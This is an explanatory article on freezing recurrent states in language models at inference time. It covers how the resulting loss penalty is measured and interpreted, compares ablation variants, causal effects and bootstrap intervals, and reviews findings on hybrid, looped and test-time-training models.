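# Freezing a recurrent state at inference: what the loss penalty says about a component of a language model

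## What are a recurrent state, an ablation and a loss penalty?

Some language models contain components that carry a fixed-size set of numbers, called a recurrent state, from one step of the computation to the next and update it at each step. To freeze a recurrent state, an experimenter stops these updates in one component of a trained model and lets the rest of the network keep running. The loss penalty is the resulting increase in the model's error at predicting text. Researchers use this test and similar ones to find out whether a component contributes to a model's predictions, and how much. The result needs careful interpretation because a network with a frozen component is not quite the network that training produced.

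### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all positions. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss at a position is 0 nats when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2, and 4.61 when p is 1/100.

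Many papers instead report perplexity, which *StateLoop* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 does as well, on average, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8 to the four tokens that actually follow. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22 nats, so the mean loss is 1.15 nats and the perplexity is about 3.2. When a component is disabled and the model runs on the same text again, the third probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the others stay the same. The mean loss rises to 1.73 nats and the perplexity to 5.6. The loss penalty is the difference between the two means, 0.58 nats per token. The whole penalty comes from the third token, but you can't tell this from the mean alone.

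Adding one nat to the loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.72, whatever the starting point, while adding 0.01 nats raises it by about 1%. The same result therefore looks very different in the two units. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, disabled the six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The loss rose from 2.03 to 6.44 nats, a penalty of 4.41, and perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625.

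### Layers, the residual stream and attention

Most current language models are Transformers or descendants of them. At each position in the text, such a model holds a vector, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token. Each layer then computes a new vector from it and adds the result on:

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

The running sum is the residual stream. *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes how all layers read from it and add to it. If a layer adds nothing, the layers after it still receive a vector of the right size, and the network still produces a prediction. Some recent models don't use a plain sum. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly,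 according to Kimi (2026).

A layer usually contains a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and a token mixer, which moves information between positions. The standard mixer is softmax attention, which computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It scores the current position's query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. It therefore has to keep every past key and value in memory, so memory use grows with the length of the text, and the total work grows with the square of the length.

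### The recurrence

A recurrent mixer keeps a state of fixed size in place of that growing store. At token t it computes

S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + write_t

Here S_t is the state, usually a matrix. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, and write_t is what the layer adds. To produce an output, the layer multiplies the transposed state by the current query: o_t = S_tᵀ q_t. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) puts several of the main designs into one notation. The table uses that notation to show the two terms for each design, and adds gated linear attention. In the table, k_t and v_t are the current key and value, I is the identity matrix, and the layer computes α_t and β_t, both between 0 and 1, from the current token.

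| Design | A_t | write_t | What happens to the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | k_t v_tᵀ | All of it stays |
| Mamba-2, a state space model | α_t I | k_t v_tᵀ | All of it fades at one rate |
| Gated linear attention | Diag(α_t) | k_t v_tᵀ | Each key channel fades at its own rate |
| DeltaNet (the delta rule) | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | β_t k_t v_tᵀ | The entry under the current key gives way to the new value |
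| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | β_t k_t v_tᵀ | It fades, and the entry under the current key gives way |

For example, suppose the state holds the value 5 under a key of length one, and a token arrives with the same key and the value 3. Linear attention adds the two values, so a query for that key returns 8. Mamba-2 with α = 0.9 first shrinks the old value to 4.5, so the query returns 7.5. The delta rule reads the value stored under the key and writes only a correction, so the query returns 3 with β = 1 and 4 with β = 0.5.

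Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that uniform decay cannot drop one association without weakening all the others, while the delta rule edits one association at a time and so cannot clear out stale material quickly. Their Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, combines decay with the delta rule. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer of Kimi K3, refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each key channel its own decay rate.

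The state has a fixed size under all of these rules. Its dimensions determine how many key-value pairs it can hold without interference, and a long text exceeds that number. Recurrent layers are therefore typically weak at exact recall of something many pages back, which attention typically does well.

Freezing sets A_t to the identity and write_t to zero from a chosen step onwards. The layer still computes a query and produces an output at each token, but from a state that no longer changes.

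### Recurrence along the text and recurrence in depth

The index t above counts tokens. This is token recurrence: the state travels along the text. A second family of models has depth recurrence, in which a state passes repeatedly through the same layers while the tokens stay the same. Such models are called looped. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as

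h_(r+1) = F(h_r), for r = 0, …, R − 1

where F is a block of layers with one set of weights and R is the number of passes. The state h_r consists of one vector per token. If the block has L layers, the model performs R × L layer applications while storing the weights of only L layers. The Universal Transformer, an early example, applied a single layer over and over. Huginn, a more recent model, loops a block of four layers and keeps its input and output layers outside the loop.

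Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has its own weights and runs once, so the term depth recurrence does not apply. The residual stream does carry a vector from layer to layer, though, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a residual sum over layers as having the same form as a recurrent state over time.

The update rules above apply whether the index runs over tokens or over depth. StateLoop, the looped Transformer of Song and colleagues, has an additional state for each token and updates it once per pass with a Mamba-type decay rule. The direction affects what information a freeze removes. A frozen token-recurrent state contains nothing from the text after the freeze, whereas a frozen depth-recurrent state belongs to a token the model has already received and lacks only the results of later passes.

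### Why it matters whether a model uses its state

Whether a model uses its recurrent state once mattered mainly to people who designed recurrent layers, but models released in 2025 and 2026 have made it a practical question. Hybrid models combine attention with token-recurrent modules to process long texts with less compute and still recall details exactly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released hybrids. In Qwen3.5, three of every four mixing layers are recurrent. In the Granite models that Zeng et al. studied, only 4 of 40 layers use attention. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, according to SemiAnalysis. Anyone who wants to compress such a model or explain its behaviour needs to know what the recurrent layers contribute, because they make up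 most of its mixing layers.

A recurrent layer does not necessarily contribute anything to the model that contains it. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, examined ordinary Transformers that a published method had converted into hybrids. Each converted layer mixed attention over a short window of recent tokens with linear attention over everything earlier. They switched off each part in turn and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Their converted Mistral-7B scored 65.5% with both parts on and 65.6% with the window alone. With linear attention alone it scored 34.8%, about the same as with no attention at all (34.4%). The converted model bypassed its recurrent state, which could not be seen from the overall score. Those benchmarks may need little beyond the recent window, so the finding applies only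 to these conversions on these tasks, and hybrids trained from scratch need to be tested separately.

For looped models, what is at stake is mostly computing time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, these models match ordinary Transformers of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Other groups now add loops to existing models, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes recurrence as a third axis of scaling, next to parameters and training tokens. However, in Song and colleagues' timings of a plain looped model, a fifth pass added 25% to the time per token. That time is wasted if the state barely changes in the last pass or if the changes don't affect the prediction.

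### Two kinds of ablation

In an ablation, researchers remove or disable part of a system to learn what that part contributed. The word and the logic come from the study of brains. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of the brains of living animals and recorded which abilities they lost. In the 1970s Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, applied the idea to computer systems, with the condition that the system must degrade gracefully, because researchers learn little about a part if the program crashes without it.

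Neural networks meet the condition fairly well. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a small recurrent network to map written words to meanings, then deliberately damaged its units and connections. The network made reading errors much like those of patients with deep dyslexia. Damage to almost any part of the network produced the same characteristic mix of errors, which made it hard to use the errors to locate a function.

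In work on language models, "ablation" refers to two procedures. An inference-time ablation disables part of a trained network while it runs, with all weights unchanged. Borobia and colleagues did this by replacing h_l + f_l(h_l) with h_l, so that the layer's input passed through unchanged. The operation is reversible, and the experimenter can compare the damaged and intact networks on exactly the same tokens. It also takes little compute, so Borobia and colleagues could run 84 conditions on one model using a single GPU. Freezing a state is an inference-time ablation, as are its variants, such as resetting the state to zero or blocking its output.

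A retrained ablation, the usual kind in papers that propose a new architecture, trains a new model without the part and compares it with the full one. Each variant requires a whole training run, which took 25 billion tokens for StateLoop's smaller models. The remaining weights can adapt to the absence during that run, so a retrained ablation measures how much better a model does when trained with the part than without it, while an inference-time ablation measures how much an already trained model depends on the part. The two results can differ widely. On StateLoop, perplexity rose from 9.04 to 9.25 in a retrained ablation and to 18.41 in a freeze, though the two tests also treated the state differently.

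### Effect, necessity and mechanism

A reader might make three different claims based on a loss penalty. The weakest is that the part affects the output, which a penalty clearly above zero establishes for the text and intervention tested. A stronger claim is that the part is necessary, meaning that the model could not do the job without it. Whether that is true depends on what the rest of the network can do without the part, and on whether the rest is retrained. The third claim is that the part works in a particular way, for example that the state stores the name of the thing a question asks about. A penalty is a single number and does not describe what the state held.

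An experiment by Zeng and colleagues on Qwen3.5-9B distinguishes whether a component affects the output, whether it is necessary for the answer, and what its own output determines. Each prompt listed eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the partner of one word. Silencing one block of three recurrent layers cut the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one by about half, so the block affected the output. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated, so the block was not necessary for the answer. The researchers then took the block's output at the final position from a prompt about a different word and copied it into the run. In 99% of cases, the model gave that other word's partner. This is evidence that the block's output determines which entry the model looks up. Removing the block could not have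 provided that evidence.

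## How is a state frozen, and how is the penalty measured?

To freeze a token-recurrent state, an experimenter needs a trained model, a text and a step t0 at which the updates stop. The experimenter compares two runs over the same text.

1. Run the model normally over the whole text and record the loss at every token. This is the baseline run.
2. Start again, run normally up to token t0, and store S_t0, the state of the chosen module at that point.
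3. From token t0 + 1 onwards, set A_t to the identity and write_t to zero in that module, so that S_t = S_t0 for the rest of the text.
4. Let the rest of the network run on, including the parts of the frozen module that do not change the state.
5. Record the loss at every token after t0 and subtract the baseline loss at the same token. The mean of these differences is the loss penalty.

Both runs receive the original text whatever the model predicts, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the model continued from its own output instead, the two runs would soon contain different words, and subtracting one loss from the other would make no sense. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) scored the same 125,100 tokens in every condition of its tests on looped models. A freeze can first change the loss at token t0 + 2, because the model predicts token t0 + 1 from the output at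 t0.

In a plain looped model, freezing the depth-recurrent state amounts to ending the loop early. StateLoop has an additional state, which Song and colleagues could freeze while the loop continued. They rescaled the frozen state to match its usual mean and spread at each later pass.

### Setting the gates

Recurrent layers have gates that control both retention and writing, so the third step usually means overwriting a few gate values. In Gated DeltaNet, setting α_t = 1 and β_t = 0 makes A_t the identity and the write zero. A Mamba layer controls both retention and writing with a step size Δ_t, which it computes from each token. It multiplies the old state by e^(Δ_t A), where A is negative, and adds the new input in proportion to Δ_t. Setting Δ_t = 0 makes the multiplier 1 and adds no new input.

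*Mamba* (2023) gives the simplest case as

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

with a gate g_t between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the state and shuts out the input, and a gate near 1 replaces the state with the input. A trained Mamba layer therefore comes close to a freeze on its own whenever it computes a very small step size. *Sessa* (2026) uses the term "freeze time" for this, and describes a failure in which the layer cannot keep the step size near zero over a long stretch. An experimenter's freeze differs in that it continues whatever the later tokens are.

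The details of freezing vary from layer to layer. Mamba-3, the successor to Mamba-2, writes each token into the state in two portions, one at the token's own step and one at the next. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights at step t as λ_t Δ_t for the current token and (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t for the previous one. Here Δ_t is the step size, α_t is the retention, and λ_t is a value between 0 and 1 that the layer computes. If the step size drops to zero at t0 + 1, the second portion of token t0 is never written. A layer divides its state into parallel units called heads, and in some of them λ is close to zero, so the second portion holds most of the token and the freeze loses almost all of token t0.

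Two mistakes in the code can corrupt the comparison. The first is to save a reference to the state instead of a copy. Qwen3.5's implementation of Gated DeltaNet overwrites its state in place, so the saved state changes as the run continues. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) avoids this by making a full copy of the cache for each condition. The second mistake is to take the baseline from one implementation and the frozen run from another. Chang and colleagues found that the fast low-precision code released with Mamba-3 differed by 0.3% to 0.7% from a high-precision version of the same equations, and a difference of that kind would be counted as part of the penalty. They therefore ran their modified code with an intervention of size zero and checked that it reproduced the released model's outputs bit for bit.

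The choice of t0 can decide the result. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) named a person, then gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a phone book from which to return that person's number. They changed the step sizes only at the roughly ten tokens of the correct number. Accuracy was close to perfect when they raised the step sizes and close to zero when they lowered them. In such a prompt, freezing all layers just before the number keeps it out of the state, while freezing them just after it preserves the number and prevents later entries from overwriting it. It is safer to repeat the freeze at many different steps unless the experimenter is interested in a particular event in the text.

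### What still works in a frozen module

If the state held eight word pairs at t0, a later token can still look up any of them, because a frozen module keeps computing queries.

Many recurrent layers also contain a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Song and colleagues used a width of four tokens for the Mamba-2 layer in one version of StateLoop. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes these convolutions as a local memory that comes before the state update. Freezing the state does not change them, so the queries of a frozen Mamba-2 layer still reflect the last few words. Mamba-3 has no such convolution, but it has a skip path, which adds a multiple of the current token's vector to what the layer reads from the state, and a gate, which scales the sum according to the current token. Both still work when the state is frozen.

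Setting the write to zero removes the current token's contribution to its own output, as well as the memory of earlier tokens. According to *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), a Gated DeltaNet layer updates the state before reading it with the query. The output at token t therefore normally includes what token t has just written.

Chang and colleagues show how much the current token's own contribution can matter. In Mamba-3 this contribution is λ_t Δ_t (B_t · C_t) x_t, where B_t and C_t act as the key and query. They set λ to 1/2 in one layer at a time in four released models with 187 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and split the resulting change exactly into a part from the current token and a part from past tokens. In the 443-million-parameter model, the loss increases from the one-layer tests summed to 1.19 nats. The current-token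 part alone gave 1.04 nats, and the past-token part alone gave 0.11. Although this experiment changed λ and did not freeze the state, it shows that an intervention on a recurrence can have a large effect that mostly bypasses memory. To remove only the memory of text after the freeze, an experimenter can include each token's write when computing that token's output and then discard it. In a layer with purely additive writes, the output is then o_t = (S_t0 + write_t)ᵀ q_t.

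### Other ways to disable a state

Freezing is one of several interventions that papers describe as disabling a recurrent module. They remove different things.

| Intervention from t0 | What happens to the state | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | It stays at S_t0 | All updates from later text, including forgetting |
| Blocking writes only | It fades at the layer's own rate | New material at once, old material gradually |
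| Resetting once | It returns to zero and fills up again | Text before t0 |
| Resetting at every step | It holds only the current token's write | All memory in that module |
| Read masking | It updates normally, but its output is zero | Everything later layers would get from the state |
| Skipping the layer | It plays no part | The mixer and often the layer's feed-forward network |

Freezing and blocking writes both set the write to zero, but with writes blocked the state still decays. If the layer retains 0.99 of its state per token, the state halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 tokens, and after 500 tokens 0.7% remains. Chang and colleagues describe retention by a memory horizon, the number of tokens over which a contribution shrinks by a factor of e, which is about 100 tokens at a retention of 0.99. In the 443-million-parameter Mamba-3, 219 of the 768 heads had horizons of at least 64 tokens,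 while others had horizons below two. At a horizon of two tokens, blocking writes leaves only 0.7% of the state after ten tokens. If the experimenter freezes the head instead, it keeps supplying information from the last few tokens before t0 for the rest of the text, which it never does in normal use.

A single reset has the opposite weakness, because normal updates undo it. Young derives how a one-time change δS to the state of a Gated DeltaNet layer evolves. The changed and unchanged runs add the same writes, which cancel, so the difference between their states follows δS_(t+1) = A_(t+1) δS_t. This difference shrinks whenever the gates decay the state. *S0 Tuning* (2026) measured the effect using a trained initial state instead of zeros. The influence on the model's next-token probabilities fell through the prompt and reached 0.03% by its last token. A low mean penalty after a single reset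 may therefore show only that most of the scored tokens came long after the reset.

Resetting a module's state at every step removes its memory. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning*, tested this on a small Mamba module by having it process each token on its own. Its output differed from normal by 13% at the first position and by 61% to 63% in the middle of the prompts. Dokme and Heck conclude that the state accumulates information, but they measured the change in the module's output, not in the loss. A large change in output has no effect on the predictions if later computation does not depend on it.

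Read masking keeps the state up to date, so the experimenter can switch reads back on at any point and find out which ones matter. Skipping a layer is the crudest option. When Borobia and colleagues skipped the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, they also removed the feed-forward networks in those layers, and the loss rose by 10.47 nats. Their other hybrid, Falcon-H1-0.5B, runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side in every layer, so they could zero only the Mamba-2 path, which raised the loss by 3.96 nats. They warn that the two figures come from different interventions and so don't show that Qwen3.5 depends more on its recurrence than Falcon-H1 does.

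### The penalty as a causal effect

In the language of causal inference, a recurrent state is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Earlier text changes the state, and the state changes the prediction. Earlier text can also reach the prediction by other routes, such as attention. Freezing sets the mediator to a fixed value s and leaves the rest of the machinery as it was. If L(s) is the mean loss with the state held at s, and L is the mean loss in the baseline run, then

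penalty(s) = L(s) − L

The penalty measures the effect of holding the state at a particular value s, from a particular step, on a particular text. Different values of s can give very different penalties, so calling the penalty "the contribution of the module" omits its dependence on s.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines ablation in much the same way, as changing the value of one component while keeping the rest of the model as it is. The paper compares the ablated model's output with the full model's predictions, whereas the penalty here uses the token that actually came next. It calls an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input, and partial otherwise. A freeze is therefore partial, since S_t0 contains information about the text up to t0. The penalty measures what the model gains from updating the state after t0. Measuring what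 it gains from having any information in the state requires a value unrelated to the text, such as zero, the average state over many texts, a state from a random other text, or a constant chosen to keep the loss low.

### One component, four penalties

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that every document has one of two equally likely topics, rivers or markets, and that every word is either "water" or "price". In a document about rivers, each word is "water" with probability 0.8 and "price" with probability 0.2. In a document about markets, the probabilities are reversed. Suppose also that the model makes the best possible predictions from what is in its state, and that no other part of the network has access to the topic.

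With the right topic in the state, the model gives probability 0.8 to the topic's word. Its mean loss is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats

This is the baseline, as no model can do better on such text. The experimenter now holds the state at four different values.

| State after t0 | Probability given to the topic's word | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right topic | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0 |
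| Neutral, with no topic | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| From a random other document | 0.8 or 0.2, equally often | 0.916 | 0.416 |
| The old topic, after the document has changed topic | 0.2 | 1.332 | 0.832 |

If the freeze begins after the topic has entered the state, the penalty is zero because the topic information doesn't need updating, even though the state is still the model's only source of it. If the frozen state is neutral, the model assigns equal probability to the two words, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The penalty of 0.193 nats equals the mutual information between the topic and the next word, which is the amount of useful information in the state.

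A state from another document removes this information and can also add false information. Half the time, the other document has the same topic and the penalty is zero. The other half of the time, the model confidently predicts the wrong word, at a loss of −0.8 ln 0.2 − 0.2 ln 0.8 = 1.332 nats. The average penalty is 0.416 nats, of which 0.193 comes from missing information and 0.223 from false information. Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing.

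The penalty is largest when the document changes topic after the freeze. The unfrozen model's loss returns to 0.500 once its state reflects the new topic, while the frozen model continues to predict the old topic. The gap is 0.832 nats per token, more than four times the maximum information the state carries about the next word.

In a real test the experimenter sees only an average over many documents, and different situations can produce the same average. If 23% of documents changed topic after the freeze, the mean penalty would be 0.19 nats, about the same as if the frozen state were neutral in every document.

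### Total and direct effects

The example has a single state, but a real hybrid has dozens of recurrent layers, and freezing one affects the later ones. Suppose the experimenter freezes layer 10. Under teacher forcing, layers 1 to 9 compute exactly what they did in the baseline run, so layer 10 still forms the same queries. From layer 11 on, the inputs differ. The later recurrent layers compute different gates and writes, so their states drift from their baseline values, and the later attention layers store different keys and values. The loss penalty measures the total effect of freezing layer 10, including these downstream changes.

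To find the direct effect, the experimenter also controls the later states. They record these states at every token of the baseline run, then freeze layer 10 and put the recorded values back into the later layers, token by token:

- total effect = L(layer 10 frozen, later states respond) − L
- direct effect = L(layer 10 frozen, later states as in the baseline run) − L

The direct effect depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If they restore only the recurrent states, it still includes effects that pass through the altered keys and values in attention layers.

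Either effect can be larger. If the total effect is 0.30 nats and the direct effect is 0.10, most of the damage arises because later states contain material derived from the frozen one. If the total effect is 0.05 nats and the direct effect is 0.12, the later states have compensated for more than half of the damage, and the ordinary penalty doesn't show this.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies the same idea to attention heads. The model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the measure is the margin by which it scores that name above the other. The researchers disabled the heads that normally do this and held a selected set of backup heads fixed, so that they could not respond to the damage. Fixing the backup heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Fixing a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.37. The selected heads'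 responses had therefore been making up for part of the damage.

Penalties for single layers are also a poor guide to the penalty for the whole recurrent system. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. In the 443-million-parameter Mamba-3, the past-token part of their change to λ lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when they applied it to one early layer, and by 14.0 points when they applied it to all 24 layers at once.

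### Nats, ratios and distance from the freeze

Papers often report the result as a ratio of perplexities instead of a difference in nats. Without its recurrent layers, Qwen3.5-0.8B's loss rose by 10.47 nats, which is a perplexity ratio of about 35,200. Averaging such ratios is misleading.

Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from the same model in each of five trials, to compare the damage with that from removing its six attention layers. The mean perplexity was 41,154 for random layers and 625 for the attention layers, 66 times lower. Most of that gap comes from one trial, in which the random choice included the first layer and perplexity reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, lower than the 625 without attention. If the losses are averaged in nats instead, the mean is at most 7.13 for the random removals and 6.44 for attention, which reduces the factor of 66 to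 at most two. Borobia and colleagues report the high variance and urge caution. Averaging the losses before any conversion to perplexity prevents a single trial from dominating the mean.

The mean penalty also depends on how much text is scored after the freeze. Just after t0, the frozen state is nearly identical to the one the model would have had. The two then diverge as new text replaces old content in the normal state. Suppose a freeze adds nothing to the loss for the first 100 tokens and 0.3 nats per token after that. The mean penalty is then 0.15 nats over 200 tokens and 0.27 over 1,000. Plotting the penalty against the distance t − t0 removes this ambiguity. The curve also helps distinguish a state that the model uses for recent words, where the penalty should jump at once, from one that tracks slow changes of subject, where it should rise gradually.

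The differences at individual tokens show whether a few names or numbers account for most of the penalty. Some differences are usually negative, because the frozen model happens to predict those tokens better. Averages over ordinary text can understate the effect on the tokens that depend most on the component. When Chang and colleagues set λ to 1/2 in layer 3 of their 443-million-parameter model, the loss on books rose by 0.52 nats per token. On LAMBADA, where predicting the final word requires the whole passage, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 24.4%.

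### Resampling whole documents in pairs

A penalty measured on a few hundred documents would differ on another few hundred. Researchers estimate this variation with the bootstrap. They draw documents from the test set at random, with replacement, until they have as many as the test set contains, then recompute the penalty. They repeat this thousands of times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

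An experimenter should resample whole documents to compute a confidence interval for the penalty. Tokens in one document share a subject and a style, and after a freeze they also share a frozen state, so their penalties are not independent. Resampling single tokens would usually give an interval that is much too narrow.

Both runs should also use the same draw of documents. If three documents have baseline losses of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 nats and frozen losses of 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6, the penalty is 0.1 nats for each. Resampling the runs separately could draw the lowest-loss document three times for one run and the highest-loss one three times for the other, so the difference between the mean losses could range from −1.9 to 2.1. If both runs use the same documents, the difference is always 0.1. In each of 5,000 rounds, Dau and colleagues drew 200 document indices once and used them for every condition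 and every quantity derived from it. They point out that computing intervals separately for each condition would be misleading, because the conditions share the same documents and their losses are strongly correlated.

Pairing makes very small effects measurable, but the resulting interval covers only the choice of documents. In one looped model, Dau and colleagues split a gap of 1.43 nats into components. The smallest was −0.039 nats, or −2.8% of the gap, with an interval from −3.2% to −2.4%. At another checkpoint of the same model, that component was +0.5%, and its interval also excluded zero. Resampling documents could not have revealed that the sign changed with training.

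If an experimenter freezes each of 24 layers in turn and reports the one with the largest penalty, part of that penalty is luck. Chang and colleagues therefore chose the layer using one set of books and reported its penalty on a second set.

### What to compare a penalty with

A loss penalty of 0.2 nats is large or small only relative to a baseline. The most informative baseline is usually a random intervention of the same size, because almost any disturbance raises a trained network's loss.

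Chang and colleagues replaced the current-token change in selected heads with a random vector of the same length at every token. In the 443-million-parameter model, this raised the loss a quarter as much as the real change did, while a change of matching size to the skip path raised it 2.3 times as much. The direction of the disturbance therefore matters a great deal, and its size does not explain the penalty. In Young's experiment, the random intervention did far more harm than the real one. He removed a set of learned write patterns from one recurrent head of Qwen3.5-0.8B throughout 20 passages, and the loss rose by 0.005 bits per token, or about 0.003 nats. Random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226 bits, or 0.157 nats. A suitable control for a freeze would add a random vector to the module's output at each token, with the same length as the change that the freeze causes there.

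The penalty is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of using a smaller model. Freezing the state raised StateLoop's perplexity from 9.04 to 18.41, an increase in loss of 0.71 nats. Song and colleagues also trained a version with 1.4 billion parameters instead of 410 million, which reached a perplexity of 7.61 on the same kind of text, a difference of 0.17 nats. The freeze therefore raised the loss about four times as much as the reduction in size, although the two models also differ in their number of passes and in training data. Accuracy can be compared in the same way. After the change to one layer, the 443-million-parameter Mamba-3 scored 24.4% on LAMBADA, compared with 34.7% for the intact 187-million-parameter model.

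Uniform guessing is a reference point for high losses. A model that gives the same probability to each of V tokens has a loss of ln V and a perplexity of V. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of about 12.4 nats. Without its recurrent layers, the 0.8-billion-parameter model had a loss of 12.50, so it predicted no better than a model that had learned nothing. A model can also do much worse than uniform guessing. When Borobia and colleagues removed 18 random layers instead, the mean perplexity was 1.7 million, several times the size of the vocabulary, which is possible only if the damaged network gives high probability to wrong tokens.

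## What has been found in models that carry a state from token to token?

Few researchers have frozen a token-recurrent state and changed nothing else. Most have reset the state, zeroed the module's output or skipped the whole layer, and many measured benchmark accuracy instead of loss. The results range from no effect to a loss as high as that of uniform guessing. Much of this variation arises because the interventions differ in what they remove along with the memory.

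### Clearing the state in the middle of a book

Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, ran a test of this kind before Mamba and today's hybrids existed. Attention in their 12-layer model reaches back about 512 tokens. One layer also carries a recurrent state of 512 vectors, which it updates once per 512-token block. Information from much earlier in a book can reach a prediction only through that state.

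The same trained model processed each book twice, and in the second run the state was cleared at the start of every 4,096-token segment. The two runs did not differ in the first segment. After that, the largest differences often came near the start of a segment, before the state had filled up again. The tokens hurt most by the clearing were mostly parts of names, along with chapter titles and picture captions that had appeared in the table of contents. In most cases the name occurred nowhere else in the same segment.

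| Book | Token to predict | Position | Loss, normal run | Loss, state cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baby Mine* | End of the name "Donneghey" | 60,153 | 0.004 | 12.80 |
| *Baby Mine* | "Baby", in the title on the closing page | 71,244 | 2.37 | 12.66 |
| *Another Brownie Book* | "Cox", the author's surname | 24,225 | 0.05 | 8.27 |
| *The Life of Thomas Paine* | "Paine" | 120,592 | 0.70 | 10.40 |

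The model gave the end of "Donneghey" a probability of 99.6% with its state intact and about three in a million with the state cleared.

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that the state can hold a book's title and author for more than 60,000 tokens, because Project Gutenberg's files give both at the beginning and again at the end. In one of the two books they cite, the closing line is at about token 24,225, so the 60,000-token figure depends on the other book alone, and on the phrase that gives its title and author not recurring in between.

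The table shows some of the largest differences in each book, and the study gives no average penalty. A related comparison suggests the average may be small. On books, the recurrent model had a loss of 3.53 bits per token, against 3.58 for a separately trained model with an extra ordinary layer in place of the recurrence. The difference is 0.035 nats, which is about how much the mean would rise if the loss on one token in 290 rose by 10 nats and the rest stayed the same. A state can therefore be the only source of certain facts in a long text and still hardly affect the mean loss.

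A cleared state may also differ from the state in which a model normally begins to read. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that some released versions of RWKV-7, a purely recurrent language model, did significantly worse on LAMBADA when the input lacked the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The effect was strongest in small models, such as the one with 0.1 billion parameters. Resetting such a model's state to zero in mid-text also removes the trace of that token, which adds to the penalty for a reason unrelated to the text's content. Resetting to the state that the model forms after reading the start token avoids this.

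### Freezing a memory that learns as it reads

Some recurrent layers use the weights of a small model as their state and train that model as they process the input. This is called test-time training (TTT), and the state is called the fast weights. In the simplest linear version, the update is the delta rule without decay. The layer uses the fast weights to predict a value for the current key, then writes the difference between the target and that prediction to the fast weights.

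*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) stopped the state updates in two sizes of TTT-Linear, a model in which TTT layers replace attention. Perplexity rose by a factor of 4.24 in the model with 760 million parameters and 4.46 in the one with 1.3 billion. These increases correspond to loss penalties of 1.44 and 1.50 nats, so both models depend heavily on updating their state.

A second test removed only the prediction from the update, so the layer stored each target without subtracting what the memory already returned for that key. Perplexity in the smaller model rose from 12.77 to 13.15, a penalty of about 0.03 nats. The penalty was close to zero or negative near the start of the text and generally larger later, which makes sense if a nearly empty memory has little to correct.

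The researchers warn against concluding that error correction provides 2% of the memory's value, because perplexity is nonlinear, the parts were trained together, and the remaining term still depends on the state. Freezing the state measures the benefit of updating it at all, but can't show whether this particular update rule is necessary. The second test suggests that on this text a simpler write does nearly as well, even without retraining.

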